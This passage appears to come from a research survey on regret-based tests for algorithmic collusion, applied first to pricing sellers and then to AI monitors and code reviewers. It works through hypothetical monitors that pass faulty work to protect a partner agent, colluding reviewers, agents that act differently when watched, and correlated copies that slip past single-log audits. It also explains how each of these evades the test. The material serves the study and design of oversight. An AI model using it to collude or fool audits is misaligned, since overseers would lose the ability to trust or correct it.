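The method for working this out comes from research on search advertising. Advertisers bid for clicks, and an analyst can see the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists usually infer this value by assuming the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that advertisers learn well enough to have low external regret. Since they did not know how low, they looked for every pair of value and regret consistent with the bids.

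For example, suppose an advertiser varied its bids over 1,000 auctions and got 100 clicks for $40. The analyst, who knows the auction rules and the other bids, calculates what two fixed bids would have achieved:

| | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What the advertiser did | 100 | $40 |
| Low bid throughout | 60 | $18 |
| High bid throughout | 130 | $55 |

The low bid would have saved $22 and lost 40 clicks, so it would have been better if a click is worth less than $0.55. The high bid would have bought 30 more clicks for $15, so it would have been better if a click is worth more than $0.50. Every value is below $0.55 or above $0.50, so the advertiser has some regret whatever a click is worth. Its regret is lowest, at about $0.86, if a click is worth about $0.53. If a click is worth $1, its regret is $15.

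In general, let ΔP(b) be the change in clicks per auction from always bidding b, and ΔC(b) the change in cost. A value v and a regret ε fit the log if

$$v\,\Delta P(b)\le \Delta C(b)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every bid } b$$

Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of value and regret. Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining pairs the rationalizable set and prove that it is convex. The values that remain possible at any given regret therefore form a single interval, which widens as the regret increases.

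They applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts that changed their bids often. For each ad, they inferred the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value. About 30% of the ads had almost no regret, and the rest had regrets spread fairly evenly up to about 40%.

Choosing the value with the lowest regret usually gives a single answer, but that answer is not necessarily the true value. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) did this for 120 bidders whose possible values ran from 1 to 60, and found a single lowest-regret value for all but one bidder. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that assuming low regret, unlike assuming equilibrium, is not enough to determine a player's value.

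An economist can reasonably estimate how much advertisers value an ad by assuming that they bid competently, but an auditor who estimates an agent's payoffs this way has assumed part of what the audit was supposed to test.

### The cost most favourable to the seller

Hartline and colleagues adapted the method to sellers with unknown costs, to swap regret, and to logs that show only the outcome of the chosen price. For an assumed cost c, the gain from replacing price p with price q is

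$$\big[q\,x(q)-p\,x(p)\big]-c\,\big[x(q)-x(p)\big]$$

where x(p) and x(q) are the seller's average sales at the two prices in the rounds when it charged p. Undercutting increases sales, so the second bracket is positive and a higher assumed cost makes undercutting look less profitable. If the assumed cost is too high, though, the seller will appear to regret not charging more.

The lowest swap regret at any cost that the auditor considers possible is the seller's plausible regret:

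$$\text{plausible regret}=\min_{c}\ \max_{\sigma}\ R(\sigma,c)$$

Here R(σ, c) is the average gain from replacement rule σ at cost c. The minimum is easy to find because swap regret is a convex function of the assumed cost.

The test thus assumes the costs most favorable to the seller, but for the outcomes of untried prices it uses the highest regret consistent with the log. This is partly for a practical reason, since a seller can show what an untried price would earn by trying it but cannot prove its costs through any choice of prices. Hartline adds that judges are reluctant to rule on what is in a seller's mind. Sellers can exploit this leniency by acting as though their costs were higher, but Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators faced this problem before algorithms set prices, and that the test only has to address the new problems that algorithms create.

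### A simulation in which the wrong cost clears the seller

In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could benefit from this leniency without anyone intending it. They ran the simulation described earlier 100 times, with prices from 0.05 to 0.95. In each run, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 compete for a million rounds.

Both sellers used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. Each algorithm kept one estimate of how good each price was, starting with high estimates so that it would try every price. It charged the price with the highest estimate, except in 1% of rounds, when it explored. After each round, it moved its estimates 5% of the way towards the latest profit plus 0.99 times its highest current estimate.

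The sellers earned 0.169 and 0.122 a round at their usual prices of 0.60 and 0.65. They would have earned 0.159 and 0.114 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium, with prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The researchers audited the logs and estimated Seller 1's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost and about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, Seller 1 fails if the auditor knows its cost but passes if the auditor considers a cost of 0.3 possible.

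The demand model shows why. Seller 1 actually charges 0.60. If Seller 2 always charges 0.65, Seller 1's average profit at each price is as follows.

| Assumed cost | Price 0.50 | Price 0.55 | Price 0.60 | Price 0.65 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1755 | 0.1749 | 0.1694 | 0.1588 | 0.0061 |
| 0.20 | 0.1316 | 0.1361 | 0.1355 | 0.1299 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.1097 | 0.1166 | 0.1186 | 0.1155 | 0 |
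| 0.30 | 0.0878 | 0.0972 | 0.1016 | 0.1011 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.0658 | 0.0778 | 0.0847 | 0.0866 | 0.0019 |

If the auditor assumes a cost between about 0.21 and 0.31, the best available price is 0.60, so Seller 1 has no regret. The estimates from the simulated logs are higher than the figures in the table, probably because of the sellers' exploration and the upward bias in such estimates.

Better estimates would not solve the problem, because Seller 1 still passed at an assumed cost of 0.25 when its regret was calculated exactly from the true demand. In longer simulations, its regret at its true cost persisted, while its regret at a cost of 0.25 faded except for the regret from exploring, so more data makes the false pass more certain.

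Hartline and colleagues propose to remedy this by narrowing the range of costs. US antitrust law has per se rules, which forbid a practice outright, and a "rule of reason", under which a court examines a practice's purpose and effects in its market. They present the audit as a per se rule and would use the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable. In the table's example, Seller 1 would have no regret unless the auditor ruled out every cost above 0.21, about twice the true cost. That may be feasible for petrol, which has a published wholesale price, but it would be harder for a hotel room, whose cost depends partly on what else the hotel could do with it.

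### Telling the algorithm a false cost

Hartline and colleagues distinguish the simulated sellers from a seller who deliberately enters a false cost into its pricing software. In the simulation, each algorithm had the true cost and still arrived at prices that looked competitive for a seller with a higher cost. The researchers count only the simulated behavior as algorithmic collusion, because in the other case the seller is responsible for the deception.

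They also suggest that pricing software from outside vendors could log the cost each seller enters. An auditor who used those costs would fail Seller 1, whose owner entered 0.1. But suppose the two owners had entered costs of 0.26 and 0.36 into algorithms with low swap regret. Prices of 0.60 and 0.65 are an equilibrium for sellers with those costs. The algorithms could settle at those prices with no regret at the logged costs, and both owners would earn more than in the competitive outcome.

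Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied when people gain by misleading their own agents in this way. One example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly can't do better than to bid the item's true value. The result is different if two people each report a value to their own agent, which bids using exponential weights. If the reported values are 1 and 0.5, the first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

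A user whose true value is 0.4 therefore gains by reporting 1. The user would always lose to a rival with a value of 0.5 by reporting truthfully, but always wins with the false report and makes about 0.13 a round. The log looks like that of an honest bidder with a value of 1, and the agent has almost no regret at that value. Its regret at the true value is also small, because it overpays only when the rival bids more than 0.4. If the rival's bids were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this regret would be 0.01 a round.

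False reports can also help bidders at the auctioneer's expense. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots in which two users each valued a click at 1. The users did best when one exaggerated its value as much as possible and the other somewhat understated its own. The auctioneer then received 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both reported truthfully.

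In other settings, users who mislead their agents end up competing harder. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two firms that choose how much to produce, with true unit costs of 1/2. Each firm gains by telling its agent that the cost is lower, because the agent then produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, they report costs of 2/5 and each produces 1/5 instead of 1/6. The price falls from 2/3 to 3/5, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50. A mismatch between reported and true payoffs is therefore not in itself a sign of collusion, but it does mean that an agent's low regret under the payoffs its owner gave it is little evidence of whether the owner is competing.

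### Scoring an agent that has no production cost

An AI agent that reviews code or monitors another model has no production cost for an auditor to estimate. The auditor can score the agent on the task the company assigned it, or infer a goal from its behaviour and score it on that.

Suppose a monitor reviews items that a simple filter has already marked as suspicious, so faults are common. The monitor flags 4,000 of 10,000 items, and 3,600 of those are faulty. It passes the other 6,000 to protect the agent that produced them, though 4,200 of these are faulty. The company assigns a payoff of 1 to each correct verdict and 0 to each wrong one. Flagging those 6,000 items instead would have corrected 4,200 verdicts and made 1,800 correct ones wrong, so the monitor's swap regret is (4,200 − 1,800) / 10,000 = 0.24 per item.

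An auditor who inferred the monitor's goal could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the monitor considers a false alarm three times as bad as a missed fault. Flagging the passed items would then have avoided 4,200 missed faults but caused 1,800 false alarms, which are as bad as 5,400 missed faults. Passing the flagged items would also have made things worse, so the monitor has no regret at these payoffs. If the auditor assumed the most favourable goal for the monitor, as plausible regret assumes the most favourable cost for a seller, the monitor would pass the test.

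The example leaves only the weight on false alarms unspecified. If the auditor could assume any goal, every log would pass, because an agent that is indifferent between all its actions can't regret any of them. The auditor has much less freedom when only a seller's cost is unknown, because the seller's payoff is always its margin times its sales. There is therefore regret in some logs at every cost the auditor considers possible.

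A regulator gives sellers the benefit of the doubt because it can't see their costs and didn't choose them. But a company that audits its own monitor decided what the monitor is for, so it should use the payoff it assigned, even if the monitor is pursuing something else. The company wants to catch a monitor that consistently protects another agent, and such a monitor may have no regret when measured against the goal it is pursuing.

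High regret on the assigned task doesn't prove collusion. The monitor in the example may be protecting its partner, or it may have learned in training to avoid false alarms. After the monitor fails the test, the company can investigate by inferring its goal from its verdicts. If the verdicts on one agent's work fit a high weight on false alarms, but those on every other agent's work fit equal weights on false alarms and misses, a general tendency to avoid false alarms doesn't explain the difference.

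Using the assigned payoff also makes the company responsible for choosing it well. If the company rewards two reviewers for agreeing, they can approve everything without regret, as in the earlier example.

### When nobody checks what the monitor passed

Calculating the 0.24 required knowing how many passed items were faulty. In practice, investigators often look only at the items that a monitor flags, which is called the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes it for calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to screen the case in.

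A monitor's log is missing more payoff information than a seller's log. The seller's log always shows what the chosen price earned, though not what other prices would have earned. When a monitor passes an item that nobody checks, its log doesn't show even the payoff of passing it.

An honest monitor might also flag 4,000 items, of which 3,600 are faulty, and pass 6,000, of which only 600 are faulty. Unless someone checks the passed items, its log contains the same counts as the colluding monitor's. The table shows each monitor's swap regret under different assumptions.

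| How the auditor treats passed items | Honest monitor | Colluding monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the truth | 0 | 0.24 |
| Counts them all as faulty | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Counts them all as sound | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves them out | 0 | 0 |

Counting items with unknown outcomes against the monitor follows the logic of pessimistic regret, but the honest monitor then fails for lack of evidence that only the company could have collected. The colluding monitor passes if the auditor instead counts these items in its favour or leaves them out. An auditor might leave them out without noticing, by calculating regret only from items with known outcomes.

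Counting unchecked passes as correct is especially risky if the company also rewards the monitor for them, because the monitor would then get the maximum reward by passing everything, whether or not it was coordinating with other AIs.

### What random checks cost

The company can solve this problem by checking a random sample of the passed items. After the monitor has given its verdicts, a separate system selects each passed item with probability q, and experts check whether the selected items are faulty. Each checked item counts as 1/q items. This is the inverse-probability method used for untried prices, except that the auditor does the exploring, so the monitor never has to give a verdict it believes is wrong.

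With q = 0.01, the experts would check about 60 of the 6,000 passed items. They would find about 6 faults if the monitor was honest and about 42 if it was colluding, which gives estimates of 600 and 4,200 faults in total. Even with this small sample, they could clearly tell the two cases apart.

Measuring regret precisely takes more checks. If the monitor passes a share s of all items and a fraction f of those are faulty, the gain from flagging them instead is

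$$s\,\big[f-(1-f)\big]=s\,(2f-1)$$

In the example, s is 0.6, so an error in f leads to an error 1.2 times as large in the estimated gain. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,100 checks are enough to estimate the gain to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If each check took an expert half an hour, they would take about 550 hours. The same number would be enough if the monitor had passed six million items in the same proportion, so the method takes much less work per item for a busy monitor. Halving the permitted error would take four times as many checks.

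The company may prefer to check the most suspicious items more often. This works if every passed item has some chance of selection and the auditor divides each checked outcome by that item's probability of selection. Simply averaging the checked outcomes can bias the estimate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each case's true outcome equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. If the auditor checks every case that scores above 0.5 and one in twenty of the others, the simple average is about 0.73. Counting each checked low-scoring case twenty times corrects this, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few observations.

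Estimating an error rate takes far fewer checks than keeping it low by catching individual mistakes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims to keep the share of undetected errors below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, its simplest baseline is to audit each decision with probability 95%, which works however bad the decisions are because only about 5% go unreviewed. The paper's own methods aim to reduce the number of audits by using the AI's confidence in each decision. A regret test can use far fewer checks because it only measures how often the monitor was wrong, but this leaves most of the faults that the monitor let through undiscovered.

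The number of checks also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the company considers a missed fault nine times as bad as a false alarm. The gain from flagging the passed items is then s(10f − 1), measured in false alarms, so any error in f has five times as much effect on the gain as before. Estimating the gain to within 0.05 would take 25 times as many checks, about 27,000. The monitor in the example passed only 6,000 items, so the company would have to check nearly all of them or accept a less precise estimate.

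## Rare events, unused information and agents that adapt to the test

Swap regret is an average over the whole log, so the test can miss rare favours to a partner even if the auditor scores every action correctly and has enough expert checks. Suppose an agent acts in a million rounds, the threshold r is 0.01, and each favour lowers the company's payoff by 1. After 10,000 favours the agent's regret is 0.01, still within the threshold. The test is guaranteed to fail an agent only at twice the threshold, so the agent could do almost 20,000 favours before it was certain to fail, however precisely the auditor measured its regret.

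These figures assume that one replacement rule would have undone every favour. Often no single rule would have, because the agent does favours with an action it also uses honestly. Suppose a reviewer approves 500,000 code changes, including 10,000 faulty ones that it let through for its partner. Flagging everything it approved would have corrected 10,000 verdicts but made 490,000 correct ones wrong, so the favours add nothing to its regret.

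A regret test can't detect a single catastrophic round in a long log. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one round in a million can add at most 0.000001 to the average regret. The auditor could give a catastrophe a much larger loss, but that loss would have to be 20,000 to bring the regret to 0.02. The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues give as sufficient grows with the square of the largest payoff, so the log would have to be 400 million times as long, and the catastrophe would again have almost no effect on the average.

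Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to average regret for this reason. An agent can make any number of mistakes, at any cost, as long as the average loss per round shrinks to zero. They propose scoring each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in it and multiplying the scores, which gives the chance of getting through all the rounds. Regret is then the difference between a mentor's chance and the agent's:

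$$\text{regret}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action})$$

Here μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t. If the mentor is always safe and the agent has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds, the agent's average regret is 0.001. But its chance of getting through all 1,000 rounds is about 0.37, so its regret on the new measure is 0.63. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also considers a version that adds up the losses, which it describes as the "total amount of irreversible damage". In both versions, total regret must approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

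No agent can reach that goal by trial and error, so Plaut and colleagues let their agent ask the mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if advice about one situation also applies to similar ones and the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

This is a way to design agents, and it is of little use to an auditor. A log records whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. If experts check a random 1% of rounds, they have a 1% chance of checking the round that mattered.

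### Windows, partners and stakes

The auditor can make the average less forgiving by giving some rounds more weight than others:

$$R_w=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{\sum_t w_t\big[u_t(\sigma(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\big]}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The auditor can measure regret over a window of time by setting the weight wₜ to 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. Suppose the 10,000 favours came one after another, and the auditor splits the million rounds into 100 windows of equal length. If one window contains all the favours, its regret is 1. This is true even for the reviewer that usually approves honestly, because its honest approvals fall in other windows. But if the favours are spread evenly, every window has about the same regret as the whole log, so splitting the log doesn't help the auditor.

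Testing each window separately also takes more data, since each one needs enough rounds of its own. About 4,000 expert checks are enough to estimate a reviewer's regret over the whole log to within 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating it that closely in all 100 windows at once, with the same 95% confidence overall, takes about 7,500 checks per window, or three-quarters of the million changes in total.

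A harder problem is that an honest agent may be unable to pass. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) showed in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that an agent can keep its external regret low over every window of every length if it learns after each round what every action would have earned. Their method runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm on each of many windows, whose lengths are powers of two, and follows the copies that have done best. Only about 20 copies are active at round one million. Blum and Mansour's conversion works window by window, so the same agent could also keep its swap regret low.

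Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret on every window if the agent sees only what its chosen action earned. An agent that tries B once in a thousand rounds will usually miss a stretch of 100 rounds in which B is best, but trying B more often would reduce its earnings in all the other windows. An audit over short windows would therefore fail some agents that had done nothing wrong and had no better algorithm to switch to. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (2024) shows that seeing two outcomes in every round instead of one is enough for near-optimal regret on every window.

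The selected rounds don't have to be consecutive. Blum and Mansour let each round have any weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and proved that an agent with full information can keep its regret low for many sets of weights at once. The bound that Daniely and colleagues quote depends on the number of sets only through its logarithm. For an agent with ten actions, going from one set of weights to a million multiplies the bound's main term by about 2.6.

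Selecting rounds by partner is probably most useful for a company. If all 10,000 favours went to one coding agent, and the reviewer saw no other work from that agent, the reviewer's regret on those rounds is 1. About 150 checks would estimate this to within 0.25, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from zero. The company has to know which agent the reviewer is dealing with in each round, but it usually does for its own systems.

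The auditor must choose the set of rounds before looking at the results, or test the choice on fresh data. In any log, B will have beaten A in some set of rounds, and an auditor who searches long enough will find one. When Xu and colleagues chose and scored the replacements on the same rounds, their regret estimates rose as they sorted the bids into more bins.

The natural response to rare but serious harm is to weight rounds by their stakes. Suppose 10,000 of the million rounds are high-stakes and count 100 times as much as the others. They then make up about half the total weight, so favours in those rounds are no longer lost in the average. But the estimate now depends mostly on 10,000 rounds, and by Hoeffding's inequality the whole log gives only as much precision as about 39,000 equally weighted rounds. The auditor would need about 25 times as many rounds to match the precision of the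 unweighted estimate. If a single round counted a million times as much as the others, the log would be equivalent to about four equally weighted rounds, and it would make more sense to investigate that round than to calculate an average.

### Information that the agent doesn't use

Swap regret measures only how well an agent uses the information that its actions reveal. Suppose one of two actions, A and B, gives a reward of 1 in each round and the other gives nothing. Each action is better half the time, and the agent always knows which. It plays A in every round and earns 0.5 on average, although it could have earned 1 in every round by using what it knew. Replacing A with B would also have earned 0.5, so apart from chance the agent has no swap regret.

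A regret test can detect that an agent is misusing its knowledge only if the agent's actions reveal that knowledge. An agent that plays A when B is better and B when A is better has a regret of 1, because swapping the two would have made it right every time. If it always plays A instead, it earns more, but its log looks the same as that of an agent that doesn't know which action is better. Similarly, when faults are rare, a reviewer that recognises every fault but approves everything has the same log as one that can't recognise faults.

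Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a seller can keep prices above the competitive level and still pass, either by pretending to have higher costs or by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices. For example, suppose a hotel has no costs and knows which days are busy. Busy and quiet days are equally common, and guests would pay 1 on busy days and 0.4 on quiet ones. If the hotel always charges 1, it earns 0.5 a day on average. It has no regret, because always charging 0.4 would have earned only 0.4, but charging 0.4 on quiet days and 1 on busy days would have raised its average to 0.7. Hartline and colleagues accept such cases because a regulator can't see what a seller knows.

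The auditor can catch the hotel by calculating regret separately for busy and quiet days. In general, contextual swap regret lets the replacement depend on what the agent knew as well as on what it did:

$$\text{contextual swap regret}=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(a_t,x_t))-u_t(a_t)\big]$$

Here xₜ is the context, the information the agent had in round t. For the agent that always plays A, the best rule is "when you know that B is better, play B". This gains 1 in half the rounds, so the agent's contextual regret is 0.5.

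The calculated regret depends on which contexts the auditor lists. Hartline points out that a regulator who can't see the context can't distinguish low contextual regret from low swap regret. An auditor who leaves out something the agent knew will miss the regret from ignoring it, and one who includes something the agent didn't know will blame the agent for not acting on it. If 5% of changes are faulty and the auditor uses whether each change is faulty as the context, a reviewer that approves everything has a regret of 0.05, whether it ignored the faults or couldn't see them. If every round were its own context, the auditor would be comparing the agent with the best action in each round, and almost any agent would fail.

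Unlike a regulator, a company can record everything its agent receives, but the record doesn't show what the agent understood. The agent's other work might be better evidence. If a reviewer regularly flags a certain kind of fault in most agents' code, the company can assume the reviewer is able to recognise it, and calculate the reviewer's regret on only those faults in one particular agent's code. Each added context also takes more data, so with ten equally common contexts the auditor needs roughly ten times as many rounds.

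If its agent learns well, the company cannot in general avoid the question by making sure that the agent has no useful private information, as Hartline and colleagues proved in 2026. Their proof starts from an agent with three actions in a world with two possible states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **State 2** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The world is in State 1 for the first half of the game and State 2 for the second. The agent doesn't know that the change is coming, and it must have no swap regret whatever happens:

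1. In the first half it has to play Action 1, since otherwise it would have regret if the state never changed. By halfway it has earned T/4.
2. In the second half, Action 1 loses 1 each time. The agent can play it at most T/4 more times, because after that it would have done better to replace Action 1 with Action 3 throughout.
3. It can't play Action 3 in the second half either, because Action 2 would have earned more in those rounds. It therefore plays Action 2 at least T/4 times.

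The agent finishes with at least T/4, while the best fixed action would have earned nothing. It did better because it learned when the world had changed, and its switch to Action 2 reveals what it learned. In the full proof, another player replaces the world, and that player's algorithm adjusts gradually, as many standard ones do. Hartline and colleagues use the result to criticise recent US laws and proposals that try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information even implicitly. They argue that such a ban would rule out the algorithms that find competitive prices.

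### One run of an agent

A clean log also doesn't show what the agent would have done in another run. For example, a seller might flip a coin at the start to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. Hartline and colleagues would pass this seller after a competitive run, even if the auditor knew about the coin, because their definition of non-collusion, which they call consequentialist, judges only what happened.

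They had little choice, since an algorithm's average regret over all its possible runs can't be determined from one log. Their proof uses the same coin. Suppose the collusive algorithm always charges a high price, which earns 0.2 less per round than a low one would, and the competitive algorithm always charges the low price and has no regret. Averaged over the coin flip, the seller's regret is 0.1. A method that could correctly estimate any algorithm's regret from a long enough log would have to return 0.2 for the collusive algorithm on its own and 0 for the competitive one. But any log from the coin-flipping seller could also have come from one of these two algorithms, so the method would return 0.2 or 0, never the correct 0.1. This is true however long the log is, and even if the seller tries every price with some probability in every round.

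The proof depends on having only one log. A company that runs thousands of instances of an agent can do better by auditing a random sample of them. If each instance colludes with probability 1%, independently of the others, auditing 299 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one that colluded. A regulator is in a much worse position because it usually has only one history per seller.

An agent that behaves differently when tested is harder to deal with, because its behavior depends on signs that someone is watching rather than on a coin flip. The runs the auditor sees are no longer a random sample, and auditing more of them doesn't help. This is one reason Hartline and colleagues audit data from actual use instead of trial runs. If the log covers every real decision, the agent has no unwatched decisions. This protection ends when the logging does. A company that audits an agent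 for a month and then stops has evidence about that month, and it can extend the conclusion to later months only if it assumes that the agent couldn't tell when the auditing had stopped.

### Cartels that adapt to a test

Firms can adapt to a known test too, and economists have studied whether this makes testing useless or even harmful. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) models firms that bid repeatedly for contracts. The lowest bidder wins each contract and is paid its bid, and everyone sees the bids afterwards. A regulator later tests each firm on its bids from a recent period, and a firm that fails can expect a penalty. The firms know the test and its date in advance and plan around them.

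A badly chosen test can help a cartel. Suppose the firms have no costs and are too impatient to collude on their own, so the winning bid is always 0. The regulator then announces that it will penalise all the firms if the winning bid ever changes sharply, since a sharp change may mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. The firms can now all bid the maximum of 1 from the start. If one undercuts the rest, the others drop their bids to 0, and every firm fails the test and pays the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, no firm undercuts and the collusion lasts.

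Ortner and colleagues call a test asymptotically safe if a firm that best-responds in every round passes with a probability that approaches one as the data grows, whatever the other firms do. A cartel can't use the penalty for failing such a test to threaten a member that leaves, because that member can bid competitively and pass. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues explain in *Missing bids* (2023) that safe tests limit the future payoffs a cartel can use to keep its members colluding.

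Ortner and colleagues prove that as the testing date moves further away and the monitored period grows, the equilibria with a safe test approach equilibria that were already possible without a regulator. The test therefore makes hardly any new collusive schemes possible and costs competitive firms almost nothing. The proof assumes finitely many possible bids, costs and signals, costs that are independent over time, and a monitored period that grows more slowly than the time before the test.

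Sometimes a safe test makes collusion impossible. In one example, two firms have no production costs but pay a small amount to prepare each bid, and the buyer cancels the auction unless both take part. Without a regulator, both firms bid the maximum every time if they are patient enough. When preparing a bid costs 0.05, that means valuing the next round at least 53% as much as the current one. Now suppose a regulator introduces a test that fails firms whose bids are too often nearly equal. Competitive firms rarely bid so close together when bidding is costly, so the test is safe. To pass it, the cartel must accept lower winning bids in some of the monitored rounds. This makes future collusion worth less, so members have less to lose by cheating now. If the firms were only just patient enough to collude before, they can no longer do so, and their profits fall almost to zero.

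More patient cartels may survive and adapt to the test. Ortner and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, firms expect to pass a safe test with probability approaching one. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a firm isn't in a cartel, even if the test has broken up other cartels.

Ortner and colleagues report what they call suggestive evidence that real cartels adapt. It comes from about 400 auctions for public contracts in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found signs of collusion. Regulators often look for bids that are suspiciously close together. In Tsuchiura, very few losing bids were close to the winning one, and few winning bids were close to the maximum, as one would expect if bidders were avoiding that kind of screen. The gap between bids is itself suspicious, because a firm that rarely has a close rival could raise its bid without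 losing many contracts. A test for the gap is also safe. Related work offers another explanation, that a mediator helped the cartel coordinate its bids and the gap had nothing to do with regulators.

The regret test isn't quite safe in Ortner and colleagues' sense, because a seller that best-responds but never explores can fail it. But they note that a weaker condition is enough to prevent new collusive schemes: each firm must always have some way to pass without losing money. A seller can do this by running an algorithm with low swap regret that explores occasionally, so the protection against new collusive schemes probably carries over to pricing audits.

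This deterrence argument carries over less clearly to AI agents. In the model, a test deters collusion because firms weigh a later penalty against the profit from colluding now. A company can retrain or replace an agent that fails an audit, but this deters the agent only if it cares about what happens to it later and takes the audit into account when it acts.

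## Copies of one model and dependence that one log cannot show

Some coordination leaves no trace in either agent's log, though anyone who compared the two logs would notice it. Suppose a company plants faults in code changes, and two reviewers each miss a random 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults get past both reviewers, but if they arrange to miss the same ones, 10% do. Each log looks the same either way, with 90% of the faults caught and no pattern in the misses.

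No test on one of these logs can tell the two cases apart. A test is a rule that flags some possible logs and not others. If coordinating and independent agents are equally likely to produce any given log, then for every set F of logs that an auditor might choose to flag,

$$\Pr(\text{log in }F\mid\text{coordinating})=\Pr(\text{log in }F\mid\text{independent})$$

A test that flags 5% of innocent agents therefore flags exactly 5% of coordinating ones. More data doesn't help, because the equation holds for logs of any length.

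The regret test cannot detect this dependence either. If the company scores each verdict separately, a reviewer that misses a tenth of the planted faults has a regret of 0.1 on them, whether or not its partner misses the same ones. Any threshold that fails the coordinating pair also fails every honest reviewer that makes as many mistakes.

### Profitable coordination in auctions

Xu and colleagues prove that bidders can profit from coordination of this kind in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. An auditor can predict part of each bid from public information, such as the size of the order for sale, and the rest looks random. The coordinating bidders can make these random-looking parts rise and fall together without exchanging messages. Each bidder's own bids still follow exactly the same distribution as an honest bidder's.

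The seller loses because it receives only the highest bid. If two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are always equal. The average rises to 3/4 when one bid is high whenever the other is low, so bidders who took turns bidding aggressively would pay more than independent ones.

Bidders who sometimes all bid low together don't always gain what the seller loses, because an outsider may win. In one simulation with two coordinating bidders and two outsiders, the pair won 48.7% of auctions instead of 50% but still earned more. The pair's profit rose in every configuration Xu and colleagues tried where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, but it fell from 0.0093 to 0.0050 a round when the only outsider always bid 0.9.

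The simulations also confirmed that one bidder's record is little help in detecting coordination. Six statistics on the distribution of a single bidder's bids and their pattern over time separated coordinating bidders from honest ones little better than guessing would. A test that combined them, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, flagged 2% of perfectly coordinated bidders after 20,000 rounds. A test that compared pairs of bidders on the same data detected the coordination essentially every time.

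The proof covers any test that uses only one bidder's bids and public information. It doesn't cover a log that also records which auctions the bidder won, because winning depends on the rivals' bids. If the random-looking parts of two bidders' bids rise and fall together, an unusually high bid is less likely to win than it would be against an independent rival. Regret tests use the record of wins, so Xu and colleagues need a separate argument for them.

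### Regret no higher than an honest bidder's

These coordinating bidders have regret, unlike agents that follow a shared signal in equilibrium. But honest bidders who make random errors in their bids also have regret, and they had more of it in the simulations.

When an honest bidder bids too much by mistake, its rival's bid is no higher than usual, so the whole increase is an error. When two coordinating bidders raise their bids together, each faces a higher rival bid and so has some reason to bid more. In the auction model that Xu and colleagues analyse, a perfectly coordinated bidder's best response is to move half as far as it actually does, so its error is half as large as the honest bidder's. The loss from an error grows with the square of its size, so the coordinated bidder loses about a quarter as much. In the simulations, the average gain from correcting a bid fell from 0.0193 a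 round for independent bidders to 0.0047 for almost perfectly coordinated ones.

Swap regret is lower than these figures because a replacement rule can depend only on the bid. At medium noise, it was 0.0084 a round for honest bidders and 0.0068 lower for almost perfectly coordinated ones. An auditor who sets the threshold high enough to pass the honest bidders therefore also falsely passes the coordinating ones.

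Only part of this argument has a proof. Xu and colleagues derive the positive regret for one auction model. They also argue that bidders who kept adjusting towards their best responses would return to ordinary competition. Coordination of this kind therefore can't be profitable, leave each bidder's bids unchanged and be an equilibrium at the same time. The claim that it causes no more regret than honest noise rests on simulations with two to four coordinating bidders, several noise levels and two distributions of values. They leave it as a conjecture for auctions in general.

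The claim also depends on honest bidders making errors. If they all responded almost perfectly to the market, the auditor could set the threshold close to zero and fail the coordinating bidders. A regulator could push the market in that direction by failing noisy bidders and telling them to adopt algorithms with low swap regret, but many of the firms it failed at first would be honest.

### How alike copies of a model behave

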